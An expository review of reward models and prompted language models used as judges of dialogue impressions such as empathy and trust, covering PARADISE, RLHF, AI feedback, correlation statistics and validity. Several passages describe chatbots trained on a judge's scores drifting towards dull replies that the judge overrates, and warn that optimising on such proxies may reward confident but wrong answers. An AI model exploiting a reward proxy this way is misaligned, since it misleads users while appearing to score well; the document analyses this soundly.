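# Reward models as automatic judges of empathy, trust and other dialogue impressions

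## What a dialogue impression is and how a reward model scores it

A dialogue impression is what a person reports feeling about a conversation partner over a whole conversation, such as how empathetic or trustworthy the partner seemed. Chatbot developers collect these reports with questionnaires, which are slow and cost money, so researchers have trained language models to predict the answers. A reward model is a model that takes in a dialogue or a single reply and outputs a number. Developers can use these numbers to compare chatbots, or to train a chatbot towards replies that score higher. A "judge" is any model whose scores stand in for people's ratings, whether it was trained to give them or just prompted to.

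Suppose Mira tells a chatbot that she has a job interview in the morning and cannot sleep. The chatbot replies that nerves before an interview are normal and asks what worries her most. She says it is the question about salary. The chatbot advises her to name a figure first, adds that this always works, and wishes her luck. Afterwards Mira fills in a form with two ratings from 0 to 10. She gives 8 for empathy because she liked being asked about her worries, and 4 for trust because she doubted that the advice always works.

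A dimension is one named impression that users rate separately. The two here are empathy and trust, but real questionnaires have more. In *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems* (Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues, 2021), 32 crowdworkers chatted with each of 25 systems for fifteen turns a side, then rated thirteen statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The trust statement was "I felt that what the system said was trustworthy". The empathy statement was "I was able to empathize with the system utterances", which is about the user's empathy for the system, not the system's empathy for the user. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which students were asked whether their conversational partner "had genuine empathy". Mira might well answer 8 to one of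 these empathy questions and 3 to the other, so the wording of the question matters more than the name of the dimension.

### Why the questions concern a whole conversation

A researcher could ask Mira to rate every reply, then average her ratings. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons why the average may differ from her final verdict. Some faults, such as repetition and self-contradiction, only show up over several turns. Psychologists have also found that people weigh the beginning and end of a sequence more heavily than its middle, and Mira's chatbot made its dubious claim near the end.

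Repetition is a problem for empathy in particular, though each repetitive reply might look warm to someone who saw it alone. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tagged supportive replies for ten tactics, including validating a feeling, asking a question and giving advice. After using a tactic, each of three older language models used it again in its next reply with a probability between 0.50 and 0.56. The probability was 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of conversations.

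In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of rating from 109 employees of a technology company, who held 695 conversations with chatbots. In conversations where users marked at least one reply as poor, they rated overall empathy about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's traits. This large gap does not fully isolate the effect of a single poor reply, because the comparison groups conversations that had one with those that had several.

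*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out that whole-conversation ratings capture the overall experience but cannot identify the turn responsible for it. For example, a developer cannot tell from Mira's 4 for trust which sentence to fix.

### From a dialogue to a number

At its final layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. It ordinarily uses this list to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace this last step. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a linear layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single score.

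The judge learns its weights from labels, the ratings it is trained to reproduce. Suppose it gives Mira's chat a 7 for trust, but her label is 4. The squared error is 9. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error small over many rated dialogues. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, trained a separate judge this way for each of ten dimensions. They also tried classification, in which each possible score is a category and the model picks one.

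Many reward models learn from comparisons instead. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and training minimises

−log σ(r(a) − r(b))

where r(a) is the score of the chosen reply, r(b) the score of the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, which the model treats as the probability that people prefer a. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding five points to both changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training on ratings ties the score to the questionnaire: 7 is a prediction that the user would answer about 7.

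Prompting a model for a score involves no such training. Mendonça and colleagues provided a baseline of this kind for a dialogue evaluation competition. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to score a chatbot's replies across a conversation from 1 to 5 on a list of criteria, including whether the chatbot seems trustworthy. The model writes the score as ordinary text. Other prompts describe the scale in more detail. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) includes one that requires an empathy score from 1 to 10 for every reply and specifies that polite acknowledgment alone does not earn a 7.

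A prompted judge therefore relies on the associations with "empathy" and "trust" it learned in general training, plus any definitions or examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) fits the judge to a particular group of raters, including their idiosyncrasies, and requires ratings from that group.

Generative reward models are a hybrid, which *RightDiff* (2026) lists as a separate family. They are trained to judge, but they write out a judgement before stating which reply is better. Wang and colleagues trained a generative model and one that outputs a number on the same comparisons. The generative model was clearly better at ranking replies, but most of its advantage disappeared when its verdicts had to serve as numerical rewards for training a chatbot. Ranking replies well therefore doesn't guarantee a good training signal, regardless of what the ranking measures.

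### PARADISE, the early form of the idea

Fitting a formula to users' ratings and then using the formula in place of the users is older than language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed it for spoken systems such as telephone timetable services. Users carry out set tasks and fill in a satisfaction survey. Researchers record whether each task succeeded and what it cost, for example in utterances or in repairs after a misunderstanding. Linear regression then finds the weights with which these measures best predict satisfaction:

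performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success corrected for chance, each cᵢ is a cost, α and the wᵢ are the weights, and N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical data for sixteen users. The weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, and together the two measures accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The fit was weaker with real users in the 1999 study *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*. Its best formula for a train-schedule system used speech-recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time, and accounted for 55% of the variance.

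Walker and colleagues noted in 1997 that once the weights are known, researchers no longer need to collect satisfaction ratings. A dialogue judge is meant to remove the same need, and Elizabeth and colleagues trace regression-based judges back to this earlier work. Walker and colleagues also urged caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that later experiments showed the framework could not distinguish between groups of users. The main technical change since then is that a reward model extracts its own predictors from the text instead of using ones picked by hand. This lets it detect qualities such as tone but makes it much harder to see what a score depends on.

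With PARADISE, one can at least inspect the formula that predicts satisfaction. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to dialogues in which programmers asked a coding assistant whether medical-records software met privacy requirements. Shorter replies, fewer turns spent delivering information and more initiative from the assistant predicted satisfaction. Task success dropped out during fitting, which left the formula with no term for correctness. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, this is thin evidence that users don't care about correctness. But the researchers warn against optimising an agent on the formula, because that would likely produce a system whose wrong answers are more convincing.

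### Two things called AI feedback

The standard method for training a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), people rank a model's outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people ranked the same output, fit a reward model to the result, and train the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. Training on "AI feedback" sometimes still involves people, but at an earlier stage.

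In the best-known study of dialogue impressions, *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on users' own ratings of twelve impressions and used its scores to train chatbots. They call this AI feedback because a model provides the signal during training, but that model still depends on human ratings. The method is close to ordinary RLHF, as described in the four steps above, but uses ratings instead of rankings.

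In the other usage, a model also writes the labels. The influential example is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model compares two candidate replies against written principles, and its choices then train a reward model or the chatbot directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one reply with the probability that a model does. Some researchers use the term for both cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, applies it wherever an AI model provides the rewards.

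The difference affects what a good test result means. If Mira's 4 trained the judge, then a judge that predicts such labels well is predicting people. If another model supplied the 4, the judge may reproduce its labels almost perfectly without anyone having checked them against a user. (The labelling model may have learned from human ratings at some earlier stage, in which case people's opinions enter at one more remove.)

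### Checking a judge and training on its scores

Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If five users rate trust at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same conversations 6.5, 6.2, 8, 8.5 and 9.5, the judge has swapped the lowest two and kept the rest in order, so the correlation is 0.9. The judge's scores are all higher than the users', but this doesn't affect the correlation because only the order counts. Suh and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to score the empathy of whole conversations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.369 with averages of users' per-reply ratings. This was a hard test because 604 of the 672 conversations fell in the top two of five categories, so they differed little in empathy.

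Weighted kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Giving Mira's chat a 10 for trust lowers a judge's kappa much more than giving it a 5. Adding two points to every score also lowers kappa, although it doesn't change the Spearman correlation. Zhan and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.58 for their prompted empathy judge and describe that as expert-level agreement.

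Reliability is how consistent a rating is when someone repeats it or another rater gives it. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. Elizabeth and colleagues had too few rated dialogues, so they added two older data sets whose dimensions had different names, and entered "likeable" ratings as empathy and "consistent" ratings as trust. A judge could reproduce those labels consistently, but its empathy score would still partly measure likeability.

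Two methods for training a chatbot on a judge's scores are common in this literature. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the chatbot generates replies during training, the reward model scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out, also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the chatbot to favour the better reply in each of a set of pairs ranked beforehand. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes DPO as eliminating the reward model, which is true when people rank the pairs. Yoshida and colleagues used their reward model to rank them, so its mistakes were already in the DPO data before training began, whereas under PPO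 they entered during training as the model scored each reply.

Researchers disagree about what would justify relying on a reward model to judge impressions. One view is that agreement with users' ratings is enough, because an impression is whatever users report. A second view is that it is not enough, because a model can match the ratings by tracking something that only accompanies empathy or trust, such as fluency or general likeability. A third view is that felt impressions are the wrong target, however accurately a model predicts them, because Mira could have given the chatbot a 9 for trust without its advice about the salary question being any better.

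## The view that agreement with users' ratings is enough

If an impression is whatever users report, then a reward model qualifies as a judge once it can predict users' ratings of dialogues it did not see in training. Few researchers defend this view as a principle, but it shows in practice, mainly in how they choose a judge and what they use it for. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), for example, people rated role-play replies on six qualities, and the researchers prompted four language models to rate the same replies. They kept the model that agreed best with the people, then tried adding sample ratings to its prompt, taken either from the opening turns or at random from the whole conversation. Because the best combination agreed most closely with the human ratings, they used it to rate three further scenarios and fitted a regression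 to its ratings.

### Why ratings are the standard

According to this view, a user who gives a chatbot a 4 for trust is reporting how the chat felt to her, and there is no further fact about that feeling for a judge to get right. She may have answered carelessly, but the only way to find out is to ask her again. A model that predicts such ratings for new dialogues would therefore have learned everything there is to learn.

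Someone might object that the model is tracking fluency rather than felt trust. If users' trust doesn't always match a dialogue's fluency, such a model will put some dialogues in the wrong order, and its correlation with the ratings will drop. If the two always match, it is hard to see what harm the shortcut does. This is a good answer for the dialogues in the test, but fluency and trust could still diverge in others.

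The argument also suits some questions better than others. Several of the twelve statements that Yoshida and colleagues used describe the user's own state, such as having enjoyed the conversation or wanting to talk with the system again. Users are best placed to judge those. Another statement is that the system's utterances were consistent and coherent. Users can be wrong about that, for instance if they forget what the system claimed ten turns earlier, and a judge that agreed perfectly with them would repeat their mistakes.

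The field already uses agreement with people as its standard. Mendonça and colleagues ranked the entries in their competition by Spearman correlation with human ratings, as earlier competitions had done. The older automatic measures are no real alternative. BLEU, for instance, counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply, which makes little sense in open-ended chat, where many replies would be fine. Elizabeth and colleagues note that such measures correlate weakly with people's judgements, and describe human evaluation as the most reliable method, though expensive, slow and sometimes inconsistent.

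Sugiyama and colleagues paid crowdworkers 300 yen, about three dollars, for each conversation and its questionnaire, so their 800 conversations cost 240,000 yen. That is affordable for a single comparison, but training a chatbot needs far more ratings. Each PPO run by Yoshida and colleagues went through about 16,000 short dialogues twice and required at least 32,000 scores. Even at a tenth of the crowdworkers' rate, human ratings for one run would have cost nearly a million yen, and training would have had to keep stopping to wait for them.

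### How prompted judges did

A developer who wants to avoid collecting ratings can prompt a model for scores, but this worked badly in the competition that Mendonça and colleagues ran. The best entry was the organisers' own prompted baseline, with an average correlation of 0.17 over ten dimensions. That figure is inflated because the organisers averaged absolute values, so a negative correlation counted as much as a positive one of the same size. With the signs restored, the baseline's average is 0.12. It scored 0.06 on empathy and −0.11 on trust, so it tended slightly to give higher trust scores to chats that users trusted less. The best result for trust was 0.24, from a team that prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a description of what each score meant. The same entry scored −0.12 on empathy.

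Elizabeth and colleagues, who also competed, found that much depends on the details of the prompt. They tried three models and several prompt styles, and gave the models the whole dialogue, part of it, or a summary. For empathy, the best set-up on their validation data (dialogues set aside for such choices) used only the last 40% of the conversation. For trust, it used the full conversation. On average, the correlations varied slightly more with the portion of dialogue shown than with the choice of model. This weakens the case for prompting as a substitute for human ratings, since a developer without ratings would have had no way to choose between these set-ups.

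The competition allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. They also don't show that fine-tuning would solve the problem. Elizabeth and colleagues also fine-tuned small models, which did well on some dimensions in validation but worse on the test set. They suspect overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, but also note that the rating scales changed between the two sets, with empathy rated from 1 to 12 in one and from 1 to 10 in the other. They had 185 official dialogues, many rated on only four or five dimensions, and could train on just half of them, plus 244 from older collections. A fair test of a fine-tuned judge needs more labels than that, all from the same questionnaire.

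### How Yoshida and colleagues built their judge

Yoshida and colleagues had such data. They first presented their judge in a technical report in November 2024 (*Automatic Overall Dialogue Impression Evaluation and Dialogue System Training by Impression Feedback*), and described it in English two months later. A Japanese conference paper by the same team, 吉田, 水上 and colleagues (2025), *LLMを用いた対話印象評価による対話システム学習とその分析*, gives further details. (The names are Yoshida and Mizukami in Japanese script.)

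Yoshida and colleagues used JTransformer-Eval, a data set from Sugiyama and colleagues' work on Japanese chit-chat systems. It contains 1,600 dialogues of 32 turns each, in which the system speaks first. After each dialogue, the person who took part rated it from 0 to 10 on thirteen statements. Yoshida and colleagues used all of these except "I was absorbed in this dialogue". The original experiment would account for only 800 of the 1,600 dialogues, and Yoshida and colleagues do not explain where the rest came from.

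They used 1,280 dialogues for training, 160 for validation and 160 for the final test. This keeps the test dialogues out of the judge's training data, but the team does not report separating the raters or the chatbots in the same way.

The judge is a language model with a linear output layer. According to 吉田 and colleagues, its input consists of the dialogue so far (Cᵢ), the system's reply (Rᵢ) and the dimension to be rated (Eⱼ). If f is the judge and Sᵢⱼ is the rating that the user gave to dialogue i on dimension j, then training minimises the mean squared error

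(1/n) · Σ (f(Cᵢ, Rᵢ, Eⱼ) − Sᵢⱼ)²

over the n pairs of a dialogue and a dimension. One model handles all twelve dimensions. This makes good use of a small data set, because every dialogue supplies twelve labels for the same set of weights. It also makes it easy for the model to learn whatever the twelve ratings have in common.

Under squared error, the judge's score is best read as an estimate of the average rating for similar dialogues. Suppose many users have chats just like Mira's, and half of them rate trust 4 while the other half rate it 8. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 6, a rating that none of them gave. The score may therefore differ noticeably from any particular user's rating, even when the judge has learned everything it can from the text.

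The team trained two versions, one from llm-jp-3-1.8b-instruct, a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the other from Swallow-7b-instruct, which has 7 billion. They trained both for ten passes over the training data, in batches of 128, on eight graphics processors, and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation dialogues.

### The prompted baseline

For comparison, the team also prompted GPT-3.5 and a model without fine-tuning. A prompted model could simply write down its score, but then many dialogues would tie on the same whole number. To avoid this, one can use the probability that the model gives to each possible score. 吉田 and colleagues state the formula for the model without fine-tuning as

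AIF = (1/11) · Σ i · P(C | i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, 10

where AIF ("AI feedback") is the resulting score. The notation is confusing, because P(C | i) would normally mean the probability of the dialogue given the score. The text beside it describes the reverse, the probability that the model generates the score i after reading the evaluation prompt.

Suppose the model gives probability 0.3 to a score of 4, 0.5 to 5 and 0.2 to 6. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 4.9, the average score the model would give if it answered many times. Dividing by 11 gives about 0.45, which is no longer on the scale from 0 to 10. The division shrinks every score by the same factor, so it does not affect the Spearman correlations.

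The formula, as printed, also does not correct for how often language models begin an answer with a word instead of a number, and this could matter more. A dialogue that makes the model more likely to start with a word gets a lower score for a reason unrelated to the impression. This may have weakened the baseline, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

### The held-out correlations

The table gives the Spearman correlations that Yoshida and colleagues found between each model's scores and the users' ratings on the test dialogues.

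| Dimension | Fine-tuned 7B | Fine-tuned 1.8B | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Prompted, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.18 | – |
| Empathetic | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Respeak (wanting to talk again) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.25 | – |
| Attentiveness | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Emotion | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agency | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
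| Enjoyability | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Ease | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Topic | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Humanness | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Personality | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.06 |

The model without fine-tuning was close to useless. It tended to give different dialogues the same score, and for two dimensions it gave only one score, so no correlation could be computed. This is a little odd, since an average of probabilities should rarely be identical for 160 dialogues. Perhaps the team rounded the scores. Averaged over the twelve dimensions, the correlations are 0.29 for GPT-3.5, 0.43 for the fine-tuned 1.8B model and 0.81 for the 7B model.

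If the ratings and scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.18 between them means that, given two test dialogues with different trust ratings, the judge picks the one with the higher rating about 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. At 0.55 the figure is about 69%, and at 0.89 about 86%. A developer who compares two chatbots over hundreds of dialogues can often use a less accurate judge, because random errors average out, though errors that consistently favour one chatbot do not.

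Some of the gaps in the table are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 160 test dialogues, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.54, so the small fine-tuned model's 0.46 for empathy is not clearly better than GPT-3.5's 0.41. The 7B model's lead is much too large for chance to explain.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that the average correlation nearly doubled from the 1.8B model to the 7B model, even though both were fine-tuned on the same labels in the same way. The larger model's size may explain the difference, but the models also come from different developers and were pretrained on different text, and the experiment cannot separate these factors. Yoshida and colleagues also do not report what the larger model picked up on that the smaller one missed. Still, the gap shows that fine-tuning on users' ratings does not guarantee a good judge.

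### What the comparison says about prompting

Yoshida and colleagues concluded that prompting is not enough for judging overall impressions and that fine-tuning is necessary. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, because GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models and we can't infer from its 0.18 for trust how well a prompted model would do now. The prompted GPT-4o judge in the study by Suh and colleagues did no better on empathy than GPT-3.5 did here, which is some evidence that the problem persisted after GPT-3.5. But that was a different task, and GPT-4o is no longer recent either.

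In 2026 Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano published a journal version in the *Transactions of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*. Its abstract describes the same design, with twelve dimensions and a comparison of prompted and fine-tuned judges, and reaches the same conclusions. The main addition is a stronger claim that deriving accurate reward signals from prompts "remains extremely challenging" even with today's high-performing models. The GPT-3.5 results from 2025 can't support a claim about today's models. Settling the matter would require testing current models on the same 160 dialogues, which would cost little.

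*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using prompts instead of fine-tuning to avoid overfitting its judges to a single corpus. Four newer models rate how successful a conversation was from 0 to 10, the same scale that Yoshida and colleagues used. Some prompts ask for the score directly, while others first have the model summarise the conversation or answer questions drawn from a survey of people who had taken part in recorded conversations. By that reasoning, a fine-tuned judge's very high correlation on held-out dialogues from its training corpus could partly reflect familiarity with that corpus. A prompted judge has no such advantage, so a lower correlation might better indicate how it would perform on other conversations.

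### How much agreement is enough

Anyone who accepts agreement as the standard must still say how much agreement is enough. Yoshida and colleagues describe correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and those around 0.8 as strong, but these labels do not set a threshold. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observed that researchers had no standard or rigorous procedure for deciding when a language model may replace human annotators. They proposed a statistical test that needs only a modest set of human-rated examples. In their experiments, the models sometimes passed. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the choice of prompt also affected the results.

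Their test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the rated items, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of the human ratings. Together these form an all-human panel.
3. Replace one human rating per item with the language model's rating, which gives a mixed panel.
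4. Measure how well the raters agree within each panel, and repeat the whole process many times.

The test supports replacement if agreement in the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human one. For example, if three people read Mira's chat and rate trust at 3, 4 and 5, replacing the 5 with a model's 4 keeps the panel in close agreement, but replacing it with a 10 does not. About 100 items are often enough. As the number of items grows, the chance of wrongly approving a model stays within a limit the researcher sets in advance, and a model that is good enough becomes almost certain to pass.

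This form of the agreement view is more demanding and more honest, because it compares the model with what a person would have contributed. But if people hardly agree about how empathetic a chat was, the all-human panel sets a low standard, and a mediocre judge may pass.

The 160 test dialogues of Yoshida and colleagues would be enough items for such a test, but each has only one rating, from the user who took part, so an all-human panel is not possible. Other people could read the transcripts and rate them, but they would be reporting their own impressions of someone else's conversation. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 0.89 for trust, and nobody knows whether a second person reading the same dialogues would have predicted the users' trust better or worse than the judge did.

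### Which words raise the trust score

A high correlation also doesn't show what in a dialogue affects the judge's score. 吉田 and colleagues examined this for trust, the dimension with the highest correlation. They took the words listed under feeling trust in JIWC, a Japanese dictionary of emotional expressions, and calculated how much each input token contributed to the score. They reasoned that if the judge had learned something about trust, these words should contribute more than the average token.

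They calculated the contributions in three ways. Vanilla gradients measure how the score would change if the model's representation of a token changed very slightly. Integrated gradients follow the score along a path from a neutral input x′, such as a blank text, to the real input x. The contribution of component i of the input is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the contributions of all the components add up to the difference in score between the real and the neutral input. SHAP, which borrows an idea from game theory, estimates how much the score changes on average when a token joins various subsets of the other tokens.

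| Average contribution | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Vanilla gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust words | 1.462 | 0.002 | −0.052 |
| All tokens | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.034 |

Trust words contributed more than the average token according to integrated gradients and SHAP, but less according to vanilla gradients, which gave them a negative average contribution. The team concluded that fine-tuning had made the judge reward words that convey trust, and expected a chatbot trained on its scores to use such words more prominently.

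The methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. Suppose that a word with strength x adds x(3 − x) points to the score. At x = 2, including the word adds 2 points, and integrated gradients would give that value. But the slope at that point is −1, so vanilla gradients would give a negative effect. The team wanted to know how the presence of a trust word changes the score, which is some reason to prefer the two methods that agree.

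Even so, the evidence is weak. The SHAP averages differ only in the third decimal place, and rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about one to nearly five. The team gives no margins of error. The units are also unclear. The figures for integrated gradients can't be points on the scale from 0 to 10, because half a point per token, added up over a dialogue of 32 turns, would come to far more than the scale allows. The figures can therefore be compared safely only within one method.

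The analysis shows at most that trust-related words raise this judge's score. Showing that they also raise users' trust would take a similar analysis of the users' own ratings. The input includes both sides of the conversation, so the user may have typed some of those words. Reassuring language can also lower a user's rating. Mira marked her chatbot down because it told her that a tactic always works, but a reward model might score that kind of confident wording highly.

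### Limits that the team reports

Yoshida and colleagues examined individual scores as well as the correlations, and found that the judge gave high scores to replies that were natural but showed little of the intended dimension, such as emotion or topic. Many of these were "dull responses", such as "Yes" or "I think it's good". As a result, chatbots trained with PPO on the judge's scores drifted towards such replies.

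The team's explanation is that naturalness was already part of the human ratings. Users who found a conversation natural seem to have rated it higher on other dimensions too, and the judge learned to do the same. This is plausible because users' ratings for empathy, enjoyment, ease, humanness and wanting to talk again correlate strongly with one another, but the team did not test it directly. A simple test would be to collect separate ratings of naturalness and check whether the judge still overrates dull replies when the dialogues compared are equally natural.

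If the explanation is right, the users' ratings are themselves flawed, which is a problem for the view that agreement with them is enough. More data or a larger model would bring the judge closer to those ratings, including the part that reflects naturalness. Yoshida and colleagues call for a purer way of scoring the intended dimension, which a higher correlation with the same ratings would not provide.

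## The view that a judge must be shown to measure the quality it names

People who hold this view argue that a match with users' ratings shows that a judge can predict those ratings, but that calling its score "empathy" or "trust" is a further claim that needs its own evidence. They would not be surprised that Yoshida and colleagues' judge gave high scores to dull replies.

The argument comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just this figure and a description of how the researchers obtained it. But if the researchers claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need other kinds of evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead.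 For example, they could show that friends describe high scorers as tense, that patients with anxiety score higher than other patients, and that scores have little to do with career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl also point out that the ratings may be no better than the test. In one example, a psychologist checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist had rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. So when a test and a rating disagree, the test is not necessarily wrong. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of heat, and later trusted the readings over that sense. In principle, people could likewise trust a dialogue judge over a careless rating. But they came to trust thermometers because the readings revealed regularities, such as steady melting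 points, and a theory of heat explained them. A dialogue judge would need similar support, which a correlation with the original ratings does not provide.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This condition is hard to meet for a judge that scores what a user felt, because the feeling can affect the score only through what the user types. If Mira had trusted the chatbot completely but typed the same words, the judge would have given the same score. By this definition, a judge is more likely to be a valid measure of how much empathy a chatbot's replies show than of how much empathy a user felt.

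At least five assumptions separate "the score matches users' ratings" from "the score measures empathy":

1. The questionnaire item is about empathy in the sense that the developer means.
2. The ratings are reliable, so a user would give much the same answer again.
3. The score moves when empathy changes, and stays put when only something else changes, such as length or fluency.
4. This also holds for new dialogues, including ones with unfamiliar chatbots and users.
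5. It still holds after developers train a chatbot to raise the score.

A high correlation on held-out dialogues is some evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it cannot show that the item has the right wording or that the score responds to the right things.

### The item called Empathetic

In the original Japanese, the Empathetic item is システムの発話に共感できた. Sugiyama and colleagues translate it literally, making the user the one who empathises, but in everyday Japanese the phrase is close to "I could relate to what the system said". A user can agree with that even if the chatbot showed no understanding of anyone's feelings. In a sample dialogue from their paper, a user talks about taking photographs in Venice and the chatbot replies that it likes taking pictures too, which a keen photographer might well relate to.

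Yoshida and colleagues write about improving the dialogue system's empathy, but none of their twelve items covers whether the system understood how the user felt. The closest is probably Attentiveness, which is about whether the system took an interest in the user and actively tried to talk.

The earlier experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues allows a rough check. They fine-tuned chatbots on three kinds of conversation: short exchanges in which someone responds to an emotional situation, chats between people playing assigned personas, and long chats about people's favourite things. The chatbot trained on the emotional exchanges came last on the item, though one would expect it to do well if the item measured the empathy that a chatbot shows.

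| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Empathetic | Attentiveness | Emotion | Average of all 13 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional situations | 4.25 | 4.31 | 5.53 | 5.06 |
| Assigned personas | 4.94 | 5.34 | 4.66 | 4.91 |
| Favourite things | 6.03 | 8.12 | 5.69 | 6.27 |

Another possible explanation for this result is that users found the chatbot unempathetic by any definition. The emotional exchanges were only four utterances long, and Sugiyama and colleagues report that the resulting chatbot hardly developed a topic and just repeated empathetic remarks. Each average also comes from only 32 people, so the gap between 4.25 and 4.94 could be due to chance. The wording of the item is better evidence than these scores.

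The judge's correlation of 0.85 on this item therefore concerns how well users could relate to the chatbot. A developer who used the score as a training reward might get a chatbot that claims to share its users' hobbies. The wording of the Trust item fits its name better, if "trust" means felt trust.

### How unreliable ratings limit the correlation

Suppose Mira rates the same chat twice and gives it 4 for trust the first time and 6 the second. No judge can match both answers. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, treats each rating as a true value plus random error. It follows that

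r(observed) = r(true) · √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the ratings)

where r(true) is the correlation that error-free measurements would have. Neither r(true) nor the reliability of the scores can be more than 1, so the observed correlation can be at most the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.50, for instance, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.71.

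The formula also gives the minimum reliability the ratings must have to produce a given correlation. A correlation of 0.89 for Trust requires a reliability of at least 0.89² ≈ 0.79, and 0.85 for Empathetic requires at least 0.72. Because the correlation for Trust comes from only 160 dialogues, the minimum for Trust could plausibly lie between about 0.71 and 0.85.

Nobody can check whether the ratings were that reliable, because each dialogue has only one trust rating. To check this, the researchers would have needed to ask users to rate their chats again some days later, or to include several differently worded items about trust. The ratings may have been very reliable, or one of the formula's assumptions may have failed.

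Ratings of this kind are often less reliable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated replies from 25 language models on five traits, including caution and verbosity. Agreement between people about individual replies was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the trait. Even after averaging a median of 37 ratings per model, reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, which capped the correlations the study could observe at 0.55 to 0.78. The comparison with trust ratings is loose, because these people judged single replies as outsiders, while the Japanese users rated long conversations they had taken part in. Two users can also feel differently about the same chat without either being wrong. Still, 0.79 for a single rating is high enough that someone should check it.

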